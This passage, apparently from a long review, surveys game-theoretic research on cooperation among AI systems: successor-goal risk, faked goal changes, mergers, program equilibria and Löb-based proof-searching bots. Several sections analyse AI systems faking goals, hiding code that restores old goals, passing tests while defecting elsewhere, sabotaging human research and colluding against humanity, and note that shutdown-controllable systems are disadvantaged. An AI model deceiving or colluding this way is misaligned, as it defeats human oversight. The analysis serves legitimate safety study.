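Omohundro and Salib disagree partly because they have different kinds of machine in mind. Omohundro pictured the utility function as a separate part of the program, which the system could copy and check. In a neural network, any goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. A future system might rewrite itself to make its goals explicit, but it could make a mistake. Even small risks add up over repeated redesigns, so if each one has a 99% chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survive a hundred is only about 37%.

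Salib argues that a system's behavior will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and giving a successor its own goals. Recognizing the danger seems easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the right goals. A system would then see the danger before it could build a successor, and would wait to build one until it had solved the problem of giving it the right goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

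No such pause has happened, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could already explain the risk that one AI system poses to another. Together, these facts suggest that understanding the danger is not enough to make a system act on it. But they are limited evidence about what a system free to choose would do, because companies direct the work.

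### Holding back together

A system with a rival also has to consider what happens if only the rival builds a successor. Suppose the chess system gets 50 units if neither system builds one. If only the chess system builds one, it gets 100 if the successor shares its goals and nothing otherwise. If both build successors, it gets 70 if its own successor shares its goals and nothing otherwise. If only the theorem prover builds one, the chess system gets 20. The theorem prover faces the same payoffs.

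Suppose a successor has a 40% chance of sharing its maker's goals. Building one alone is then worth 40 units, so the chess system prefers to hold back as long as the theorem prover does. But if the theorem prover builds a successor, the chess system will build one too, because it gets 28 units by building and 20 by holding back. The game has two equilibria, one in which both systems hold back and one in which both build, and the systems would need to settle on the better one.

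If the chance rises to 60%, building a successor is worth 60 units when the rival holds back and 42 when it doesn't. Each system now does better by building, whatever its rival does, but when both build, each gets 42 units instead of the 50 it would get if both held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so partial progress in controlling successors can make it harder to agree on a pause. The chance must exceed about 71% for both systems to do better when both build than when both hold back.

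Salib thinks AI systems might manage such an agreement better than people have, because the first systems able to improve themselves would be few, might be able to show each other their code, and in some cases might be copies of each other. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable than any of them. Fear of successors could therefore give rivals an early reason to form an alliance.

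### Improvement by many services

The engineer Eric Drexler offered a different picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which AI improves without any one system redesigning itself. Developing an AI system involves many separate tasks, such as collecting data, designing programs, training them and testing the results. Drexler expected AI services, each with a limited job and budget, to take over these tasks. These services would help make better AI, perhaps very quickly, but none would do so to further its own goals.

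Salib's problem largely does not arise in this picture, because a testing service has no stake in whether the next model shares its goals. The services also work together without needing an alliance, because people gave them parts of the same job. The main competition is between the organizations that own them. Drexler also argued that developers could prevent AI systems from colluding, for instance by giving them different knowledge and objectives.

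One objection to the services model is that people will want agents too, because it's convenient to give one system a goal and leave it to find the means. A set of services good enough to automate AI research could also build a self-improving agent. Drexler accepted that people could build such agents, but thought that advanced services would already be available to help manage the danger. The services model gives good reason to doubt that AI progress has to come from systems with goals of their own, but weaker reason to expect that nobody will build them.

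### Changing goals to bargain better

A system can sometimes serve its present goals by giving them up. For example, Omohundro described a system that values revenge for its own sake. Such a system could deter thieves it would otherwise have no reason to punish, and so keep more of its machines.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions for a change like this. The system must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The first condition can be met because others may respond to the system's goals as well as its behaviour. If they responded only to behaviour, the system could adopt whatever behaviour best served its old goals and keep those goals. A villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot you unless you change your values, for example, won't settle for a change in your behaviour.

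The ability to change goals can make a system's reputation less useful. A system that breaks a promise can restore trust by visibly altering itself to value honesty, so it has less to lose by breaking the promise. Others may also become suspicious of any system that could make itself honest but has not.

Complete honesty can be a disadvantage, however. In another of their examples, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. A defender that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses the castle half the time. The attacker learns nothing from a defender known to lie, so it only raids the fields. If the defender loses 100 units when the castle is destroyed and 10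 in a raid, the honest defender loses 50 on average and the liar loses 10. A system might therefore want to be trustworthy about its agreements but not about its weaknesses.

A series of changes that each seem worthwhile can also end in disaster. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance by each giving equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful third system that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maker judged both changes worthwhile when it agreed to them, but it now opposes paperclips. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was bad by its original goals. But its allies would trust it less if it could still reject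 changes on that basis.

### Would competition make goals alike?

Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition could push very different systems toward almost the same goals. They imagine many systems with the same technology competing for scarce resources. A system that falls even slightly behind dies, and the systems do not agree to limit the competition. Each day, every system meets another in a game where both need to trust each other to do well. Each system devotes a share p of its utility function to being a good partner and the rest to its original goals. A system with p at 51% attracts more partners than one at 50%, so the others must match it or die. Competition therefore drives p toward 100%, and the systems keep little of their original goals, such as making paperclips or playing chess.

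Even under these severe conditions, there may be no single best set of goals. Miller and colleagues give an example in which an aggressive system does well among passive ones, but two aggressive systems ruin each other. Suppose systems meet in pairs over a prize of 10 units. Two passive systems get 5 each, an aggressive system takes all 10 from a passive one, and two aggressive systems lose 10 each. Both types then do equally well when a third of the population is aggressive. Competition preserves this mixture, because whichever type falls below its share does better than the other and spreads.

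Miller and colleagues present convergence only as a possibility, and even if goals did converge, the systems might not cooperate. Systems that all came to value paperclips, wherever they were, would share a goal, but systems that each came to value their own survival would be rivals even though their utility functions would look identical, like Salib's paperclip maker and its copy. Systems able to agree on a limit to p would also have a strong reason to do so, since the limit would let all of them keep more of their original goals.

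### Pretending to change

All of these changes work by influencing others. A system would therefore usually do better to fake a change convincingly than to make it, as Omohundro noted about vengefulness, because it could still pursue its old goals.

A system may do better by faking a change of goals than by making one if the chance of exposure is low enough. In the earlier example of a rival's redesign, the chess system could later get 80 units by fighting, but the theorem prover would attack at once unless it believed that the chess system would accept 60. If the chess system really changed its goals and could prove it, it would get the 60. If it faked the change successfully, it would get 80. If the theorem prover caught it faking, they would go to war immediately, which would be worth 50 to the chess system. Faking is therefore the better choice unless the chance of exposure is at least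 two thirds.

Miller and colleagues also describe a trick in which a system really changes its goals but first hides a program that will later restore the old ones. Anyone who inspected only its goals in the meantime would find the change genuine. The changed system would not want its old goals back, so it would search for such a program. But it could not be sure of finding it, because its earlier self might also have planted false memories.

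A desire to retaliate may be especially easy to fake. Others can eventually see whether a system keeps its promises, but a threat that works never has to be carried out, so years of peace do not show whether it was real. To tell, a potential thief would need evidence from the system's code or from how it had treated others who attacked it.

The argument for convergence is also weaker because systems might fake their goals. If systems are bad at detecting false goals, competition favors those that display p at 100% and secretly keep it much lower. Systems would then converge in the goals they display, but might still differ in the goals they hold. Competition would produce trustworthy systems only if they could inspect each other well enough that pretending worked less well than actually changing their goals.

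### Merging instead of trading

Two rivals could go further and merge. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems to companies, which can either trade or merge. Trade requires bargaining and enforceable contracts. A merger avoids some of this, but the owners then have to make sure that managers and staff serve the merged company's interests. Dai suggested that AI systems could avoid that problem too, by building a third system to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they had. Dai thought any society of AI systems might combine into a single system this way.

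A merger could solve the commitment problem that the redesign creates. If all the chess system's machines belonged to a successor that serves both sides, the chess system could not use them to break its promise. The successor would also not need to use machines to guard one half of the data centre against the other. However, giving the successor a weighted average of the two systems' goals has a defect.

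Suppose each system's utility is simply the number of machines working on its goal. Let x be the number that work on chess, leaving 100 − x for proofs, and let w be the weight on the chess system's utility. The successor maximizes

wx + (1 − w)(100 − x) = 100(1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

If w is more than one half, each machine moved from proofs to chess raises this total, so the successor uses all hundred for chess. If w is less than one half, it uses all of them for proofs. With a weight of 60% on chess, for example, a 60–40 split scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, but giving everything to chess scores 60. Only when w is exactly one half is the successor indifferent among all divisions, including those that give one side nothing.

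So two systems with such goals cannot get a 60–40 split by choosing weights of 60% and 40%. They could build the successor with a fixed rule to spend 60% of its resources on chess and 40% on proofs. Or they could hold a lottery before they build it, with a 60% chance that it will care only about chess. Since each system's utility is proportional to its machines, a 60% chance of getting all hundred machines is worth as much to the chess system as getting sixty for certain. The systems would have to hand over their machines before the draw, or the loser would have reason to back out. They could not leave the draw to a successor that maximizes the weighted sum, because it would never prefer a lottery to the better of the two outcomes.

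The problem is less severe if each extra machine adds less utility than the one before. If each system's utility is the square root of its number of machines, equal weights produce an equal split, and a weight of about 55% on chess produces a 60–40 split. Weighted sums are least suitable for systems with open-ended goals, such as winning as many games as possible, which also have the strongest reason to compete for resources.

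Dai (2008) noticed a related problem within two months of the original proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* describes one system that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets one unit of utility if it reaches its target and nothing otherwise, so an even split is useless to both. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever target was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, so the system with the less likely target would refuse to merge. Dai's solution was to give each system a chance of about one half. But if one system were much stronger, it would probably demand better odds, since it could expect to do better in a war.

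Differences in belief can block a merger too. In Dai's second example, two systems find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units. Each system is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, so it tries. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying either, and leave the safe shut. Each original system would see this as a mistake and refuse to merge, although the caution might be wise, since the two guesses cannot both be right.

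### Checking the successor and setting the terms

Dai argued that checking a new system during its construction is easier than proving what program an existing system is running. The chess system and the theorem prover could build the successor where both could monitor it, then transfer their machines to it a few at a time, so that neither could gain much by stopping halfway. This would avoid the problem of hidden programs in the old systems, as long as neither kept back any copies or hardware.

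Building a successor jointly protects each system from cheating by the other, but it would not remove the problem that Salib described. If neither system knows how to reliably give a successor the goals they intend, they can watch every step and still build something that serves neither of them. A merger is therefore most plausible for systems that have already learned to pass on their own goals.

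They would also need to know which goals to combine. Each side has a reason to misstate its own, for example by claiming that it has no use for fewer than 65 machines. If the other side demands proof, the system could make the claim true by changing its goals before the merger. Even an honest system's utility function has no natural scale, because doubling all its numbers doesn't change what the system would choose. But doubling the chess system's numbers in the weighted sum would let it get everything at a weight of one third instead of one half. The two sides would have to agree on a scale before the weights meant anything.

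Systems that planned to merge would still have to bargain over how much their successor would serve each one's goals. Each system would compare the offer with what it could expect from a fight, so the terms would have to fall within the same range as any other deal. A system might build weapons before the talks to get better terms. A system that was too weak to threaten the others and had nothing they needed might be left out of the merger.

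The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that machines able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so people could not count on such laws to protect them. This is a serious objection if nearly all the machines merge. If they form several groups that can't agree on a successor, the groups might still need rules for dealing with each other, though these would not necessarily protect people.

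Dai also concluded that a system that allows people to shut it down or change how it works could not easily merge with one that refused this kind of control. The partner would not accept a joint successor that people could switch off. If merging brought large advantages, systems under human control would be at a disadvantage against those free to combine.

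## Models of programs that can read each other's code

Merging would remove the need for two AI systems to trust each other, but they might also stay separate and show each other how they make decisions. In his March 2008 talk, Omohundro said that AI systems may be able to show their source code, the program text that determines what they do. People can't do this, so they rely on signals that are hard to fake, such as a degree, which employers value partly because it is hard to get. Omohundro thought AI systems might be able to prove that they would behave in a certain way. To avoid revealing its whole design, a system could help build a separate agent, similar to an escrow agent, whose code both sides could examine. This might let AI systems cooperate in some Prisoner's Dilemmas where biological creatures fail to.

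### Program games

Game theorists study a simplified version of this idea called a program game. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and outputs an action in an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, traces the subject to J. V. Howard, who wrote about it in the 1980s, and to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who defined program equilibrium in 2004.

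In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the chess system's choice has no effect on the theorem prover's, so the chess system gains by defecting. In a program game, the theorem prover's program can respond to the chess system's program, so submitting a program that defects may change what the theorem prover's program does. Showing a program is therefore more than a nonbinding message, provided the program shown is the one that acts.

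Tennenholtz's example, which theorists now call CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Suppose both systems submit CliqueBot in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where joint cooperation gives each 3 and joint defection gives each 1. The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If the chess system switched to any other program, the texts would differ and the theorem prover's CliqueBot would defect. The chess system would then get 1 at most, so it has no reason to switch.

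CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's text matches its own character for character. An extra space or a renamed variable in one of two CliqueBots makes them defect against each other. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that any rewrite defeats the comparison, even one that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. This is a serious weakness for self-improving systems, because a system that made its copy run slightly faster would no longer cooperate with that copy.

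The two systems can differ from each other, though, as long as they submit the same short program. CliqueBot could therefore work for a chess system and a theorem prover, but only if they had agreed on the program's text beforehand.

### Cooperating on proof

A less fragile program would look at what the other program does instead of how its text is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied one that later writers call DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works as follows:

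1. It reads the other program.
2. It goes through every possible text of up to k characters and checks whether any of them is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it.
3. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if it does not.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so the system can express statements about what a program will do. A program can check a proof mechanically. The theory assumes that the system proves only true statements.

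Therefore, no program can exploit DupocBot. If it cooperates, it has found a correct proof that the other program cooperates. DupocBot defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. If the other program always cooperates, DupocBot finds a proof and cooperates too, as long as k is large enough.

The limit k ensures that the search ends, but it can also cause DupocBot to miss a true fact. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, the program cannot prove this even about an opponent that always defects, while a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is far more than it needs.

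### Why two DupocBots cooperate

The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each program will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Such a proof would seemingly have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on forever. No proof of limited length could contain all that, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch and colleagues put this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% concluded that both programs would defect.

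In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains how Löb's theorem applies. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the programs' code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, so each program finds a proof and cooperates.

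The theorem's proof shows how the argument avoids an endless chain. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has a proof. Together with L itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program finds it, and both do cooperate.
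3. Therefore, if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what L states, so the reasoning up to here is a proof of L.
4. Since L has a proof, both programs cooperate.

These steps do not assume from the start that the programs cooperate. The sentence L refers to itself once, which replaces the infinite series of steps in which the programs reason about each other.

The steps leave out the limit on proof length. In 2019 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It works because a proof can refer to a very large limit without being very long itself, just as a billion takes only ten digits to write. The proof grows much more slowly than k, so it fits within the limit once k is above some threshold. Below the threshold, both programs run out of texts to check and defect.

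Checking every text in order would take far too long, because each extra character multiplies the number of texts. But the result does not depend on the search order, so two DupocBots that tried the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. A program facing many unfamiliar opponents would need a more flexible but slower search.

DupocBot can also cooperate with programs that differ from it, such as one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. More generally, Critch and colleagues found that DupocBot cooperates with programs that reliably cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy to verify. The chess system and the theorem prover could therefore write their own programs without agreeing on identical code.

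### Proofs that lead to defection

Löb's theorem can also make programs defect. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It sounds friendlier than DupocBot, and it never takes advantage of a program that cooperates. But if there were a proof that two CupodBots defect against each other, both would find it and defect. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so with a large enough k, each CupodBot defects because it has correctly predicted that the other will.

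With a very small k, two CupodBots would find no proof and cooperate. Giving them more capacity to analyse each other makes them defect, whereas it moves two DupocBots from defection to cooperation. Whether better analysis helps cooperation therefore depends on what each system does when it can't predict the other. Critch and colleagues conclude that human institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings should first adopt policies more like DupocBot's.

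A system that cares about others only as means might not want to submit DupocBot either. Under the earlier payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 against a program that always cooperates, but it could get 5 by defecting. Earlier theorists designed a program called PrudentBot to exploit unconditional cooperators while aiming to cooperate with more careful programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

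The second proof is a problem when the other program also searches for proofs, because PrudentBot has to prove that the other program's search would fail. PrudentBot can do this with a stronger set of axioms if proofs can be of any length, but if their length is limited, the proof that a search fails may exceed the limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the outcome depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long such proofs must be. Two PrudentBots cooperate if the proof fits within the limit and defect if it does not. It is therefore still unclear whether programs of limited capacity can reliably both exploit naive programs and cooperate with each other.

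### Checking the results by machine

Intuition is a poor guide to these games, so it is useful to have a computer check the reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues expressed the theory in Lean, a programming language whose core program checks every step of a proof. Their work contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months.

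Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues designed, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

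They also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and colleagues thought this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. Here too, finding a proof makes the statement true. If the program proves "if I cooperate, the other defects", it defects, and the statement is then true because the program does not cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. A designer who made the same mistake could try to build a cautious cooperator and end up with a system that always defects.

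Duclaux and colleagues then paired each of twelve programs with itself and with every other, and determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings. The outcomes of the other nine depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths.

Most of the experiments use eight of the programs. Two each take a fixed action regardless of their opponent, two are DupocBot and CupodBot, and the other four simulate how their opponent would treat some test program. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation gives each player 2 and joint defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. When the players can submit any of the eight programs, or choose among them at random, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first the players always cooperate, in the second they both cooperate 11 times out of 18, and in the third they always defect. In every fully cooperative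 equilibrium, DupocBot is chosen with a probability of at least one ninth.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that do better than average become more common. All 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the figure fell to 97.5%. These runs assume that the nine unsettled pairings go against cooperation wherever they matter. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the eight-program populations reached full cooperation.

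This is better evidence for cooperation than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium, but the result depends on the starting mix of programs. A random mix usually contains a fair number of DupocBots, which can cooperate with each other from the beginning. Where nearly every program defects, a rare DupocBot gains little because it seldom meets another.

### When each program has only a belief about the other

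Two rival systems would rarely have full access to each other's code. In a second model, Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program probabilities for which program it is facing. The program works out which of these possible opponents it would cooperate with, and it cooperates if their total probability reaches a threshold called its caution. For example, if the chess system's program assigns a 70% probability to facing DupocBot and 30% to facing an unconditional defector, it cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. DupocBot can be exploited in this model because its probabilities may be wrong.

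The model measures transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, averaged over all the possible opponents:

t = 1 − (uncertainty after the signal) / (uncertainty before the signal)

With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty before the signal is three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify the other program. A signal that removes half of that uncertainty on average has a transparency of 0.5. Transparency ranges from 0, where the signal gives no information and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, to 1, where the signal fully identifies the other program.

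Duclaux and colleagues tried two kinds of signal. One makes it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike, and the other does the same for programs whose code looks alike. They raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and recorded the level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared.

| Caution | Transparency needed, signals based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signals based on code |
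|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycle, and both sides cooperate about a fifth of the time. These sharp thresholds depend on the same assumption about the unsettled pairings. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but when caution is high it also appears at some lower levels of transparency and not at others.

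These numbers would not carry over to real systems, since they depend on eight very small programs. The more interesting general result is that programs can cooperate without complete knowledge of each other, unless they require certainty. But all the programs in a run are equally cautious, so none can gain by being more cautious than the others. Players can also choose only from the eight programs, so they can't write a new one that resembles DupocBot but defects.

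### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky has been involved in this work since its early days. The LessWrong post *AI cooperation in practice* turned a strategy he had proposed into a puzzle about programs that search for proofs about each other. He later co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with five others, which used Löb's theorem to show that programs can cooperate without being identical or exploitable.

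Eliezer Yudkowsky makes much stronger claims about real systems in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that if humanity shared the world with twenty superintelligences that had different utility functions, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" would be for the superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. People could not take part, he says, partly because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also argues that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate without seeing all of each other's code, by reasoning with probabilities about what that code might be.

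The theorems lend some support to Yudkowsky's prediction that cooperation will happen, but they show only that it is possible. They apply to players of any intelligence, including superintelligences, as long as each can examine the program that will really act. The partial transparency experiments suggest that knowing only probabilities can sometimes be enough.

If his reason for leaving people out is right, it would also exclude some AI systems. DupocBot defects against any program whose cooperation it cannot verify, even one that would have cooperated. A system whose code was too tangled for the others to analyse would be in much the same position as humanity. Twenty superintelligences might therefore split into a group that could read each other's code and several outsiders whose code nobody else could read.

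AI systems might also ally without reading each other's code. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* calls code inspection plausible but "totally unnecessary" for such an alliance. People cannot inspect each other's minds, but they can still cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly and gain from trade. The objections to Yudkowsky's claim therefore apply mainly to cooperation that depends on reading code. They matter most when other ways of securing cooperation fail, as when one side could win everything in a single attack.

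### Which equilibrium?

Letting programs read each other's code adds cooperative equilibria to the game, but mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. If the theorem prover submits a program that always defects, the chess system can do no better than to defect too.

Two systems that understood the theory would still have good reason to move away from mutual defection, unless running the search took a lot of computation. Suppose the chess system expects the theorem prover to submit an unconditional defector. The chess system then gets 1 whether it submits DupocBot or a defector of its own. If the theorem prover submits DupocBot instead, the chess system gets 3 with DupocBot and only 1 with a defector. DupocBot does worse than a defector only in less likely cases, such as against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally or one designed to punish DupocBot.

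AI systems would also have to choose compatible ways of cooperating. Some programs simulate their opponent instead of looking for proofs. Two programs that each simulate the other would never finish. To avoid this, a program can cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy its move. Each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about twenty levels on average. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player who switched to an unconditional defector would get 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average, which is much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

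Caspar Oesterheld, who developed this approach, showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that such a program and a proof searcher like DupocBot also cooperate with each other. The result is encouraging for systems whose developers never spoke to each other, but it does not extend to every pair of programs. CupodBot and DupocBot, for example, do not both cooperate.

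Agreement is harder to reach when systems can cooperate in many ways and prefer different ones. In the earlier dispute over a hundred machines, any split that both sides prefer to fighting can be a program equilibrium, in which each program accepts that split and fights over any other. Two programs that insist on incompatible splits can therefore still fight, even if they understand each other's code perfectly.

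The programs could include a rule for this case, such as drawing lots with the same odds as a fight, which would spare both sides the losses from fighting. But each side would then lose less by being stubborn, so both might demand more. They would also have to agree on the rule first, and one side might like it more than the other does. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would face the same problem with many more possible divisions.

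### Is the code shown the code that runs?

In a program game, the rules guarantee that the program each player shows is the one that acts. Two rival systems have no such guarantee, so the chess system could display DupocBot's code while running a different program.

Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. They prove that in any equilibrium where the players do not randomize, the outcome is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, no matter how much else the programs reveal about themselves. Revealing information to a rival therefore helps only if that information constrains what the system can do.

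Testing has the same weakness. If the theorem prover can only watch the chess system's program run on a set of test cases, the chess system can submit a program that behaves well on those cases and defects on the rest. Tests can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from a real interaction.

One answer is for each system to submit a negotiating program to a shared computer that neither controls. The computer would run both programs and report only the result. Neither system would have to reveal its own code, which could expose weaknesses for its rival to attack. But both would have to trust the computer, and with no higher authority to provide it, they would have to build and guard it themselves.

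Omohundro's escrow agent is a similar idea, and it could be a program small enough for both sides to check every line. Suppose each system gives the agent a bond of machines worth 3 units to that system, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, breaking the agreement against a partner that keeps it then yields 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 3. Against a partner that breaks it, breaking it too yields 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. Keeping the agreement is now better in both cases, and any bond worth more than 2 units would have the same effect. The agent would still need a reliable way to detect a breach, and it would have to keep hold of the bonds even if a much larger system tried to take them back.

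Some agreements are too broad for a bond. In the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code*, one participant considered two systems that divide up space. Each could carry out the agreement in its own region, but neither trusted the other to do so. The participant suggested that they jointly build an agent to pursue a negotiated mix of their goals. Each side could then rely on the agent's goals without monitoring everything it did. This is close to the merger Dai proposed.

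### Proofs about neural networks

DupocBot's proofs concern short programs with explicit rules, whereas today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope that research into how networks work internally will help close it. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to prove things about a general program that an adversary has written.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view can reasonably answer that two systems seeking a deal need only one pair of programs that they can verify, and they can write those programs to be easy to verify. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will cooperate, but the two systems do not need one. DupocBot cooperates only with programs it can verify will cooperate, which gives other systems a reason to write programs that are easy to verify. AI systems are also becoming much better at proofs, as the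 Lean work illustrates.

Whether a small verified program is enough depends on the agreement. If the chess system and the theorem prover are dividing up machines, they can put the machines under the program's control, and a proof about the program is enough to establish who gets what. If they are agreeing not to attack each other, a proof about a small program doesn't show that the rest of the chess system will leave the theorem prover's machines alone. The proof would have to cover the whole system, or at least everything in it that could launch an attack.

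A self-improving system might eventually rebuild itself in a form that others could verify, with explicitly stated goals and a small component that approves every action, but it would need a reason to do so. As Omohundro argued, systems in conflict gain by being hard to predict, and their designs may become more complicated as fast as their ability to analyse designs improves. If so, the smartest systems might understand each other no better than simple programs do.

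AI systems could also settle for evidence, short of proof, that a partner will cooperate. The experiments with partial transparency suggest that this can work, but only if the systems accept some risk of being cheated. How much risk is worth taking depends on the stakes. A system might accept a 20% chance of being cheated on a small trade, but not a 20% chance of being destroyed by its partner.

### Changing after the inspection

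A program game ends when the programs act, but an alliance between self-improving systems would have to last through many redesigns. A proof about the chess system's present code does not cover the code it will run next month. In the model with beliefs, a secret redesign would count as a drop in transparency, and cooperation could collapse if transparency fell below the threshold.

The systems could agree to show each other every redesign before running it. This might avert the preventive war in Powell's model, where the theorem prover attacks before its rival can finish a redesign. If the theorem prover could verify that the redesigned system would still honor the agreed division, it would have no need to attack.

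But these inspections would slow the chess system down and expose its best ideas to a rival that could copy them. If each redesign took a day and each inspection a week, a system that waited for inspections would fall far behind one that cheated. Inspections would be faster if the chess system left one small component unchanged, with the power to block any action that broke the agreement, and improved everything else. The theorem prover would then only have to check that the component could still block those actions. That could be difficult, because each redesign would make the rest of the system more capable and better able to find a way around the component.

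Hidden hardware is a problem for any such scheme. A system that opened all its known machines to inspection could still be building a successor somewhere else. Ruling this out would require tracking physical resources, such as chips and power supplies, as well as inspecting code. That might be practical inside one data centre, but it would be much harder across a planet, and harder still if the systems had spread into space.

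## Experiments with language-model agents and programs

An AI system that can't prove what its rival's program will do can still read the code and predict its behaviour. Language models now do this fairly well, and researchers have also paired them in dilemmas, shared-resource games and negotiations. The small programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed always follow their rules, but a language model can misread a rival or act against its own interests, so experiments are needed to find out how often such models cooperate.

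### Reading a rival's code

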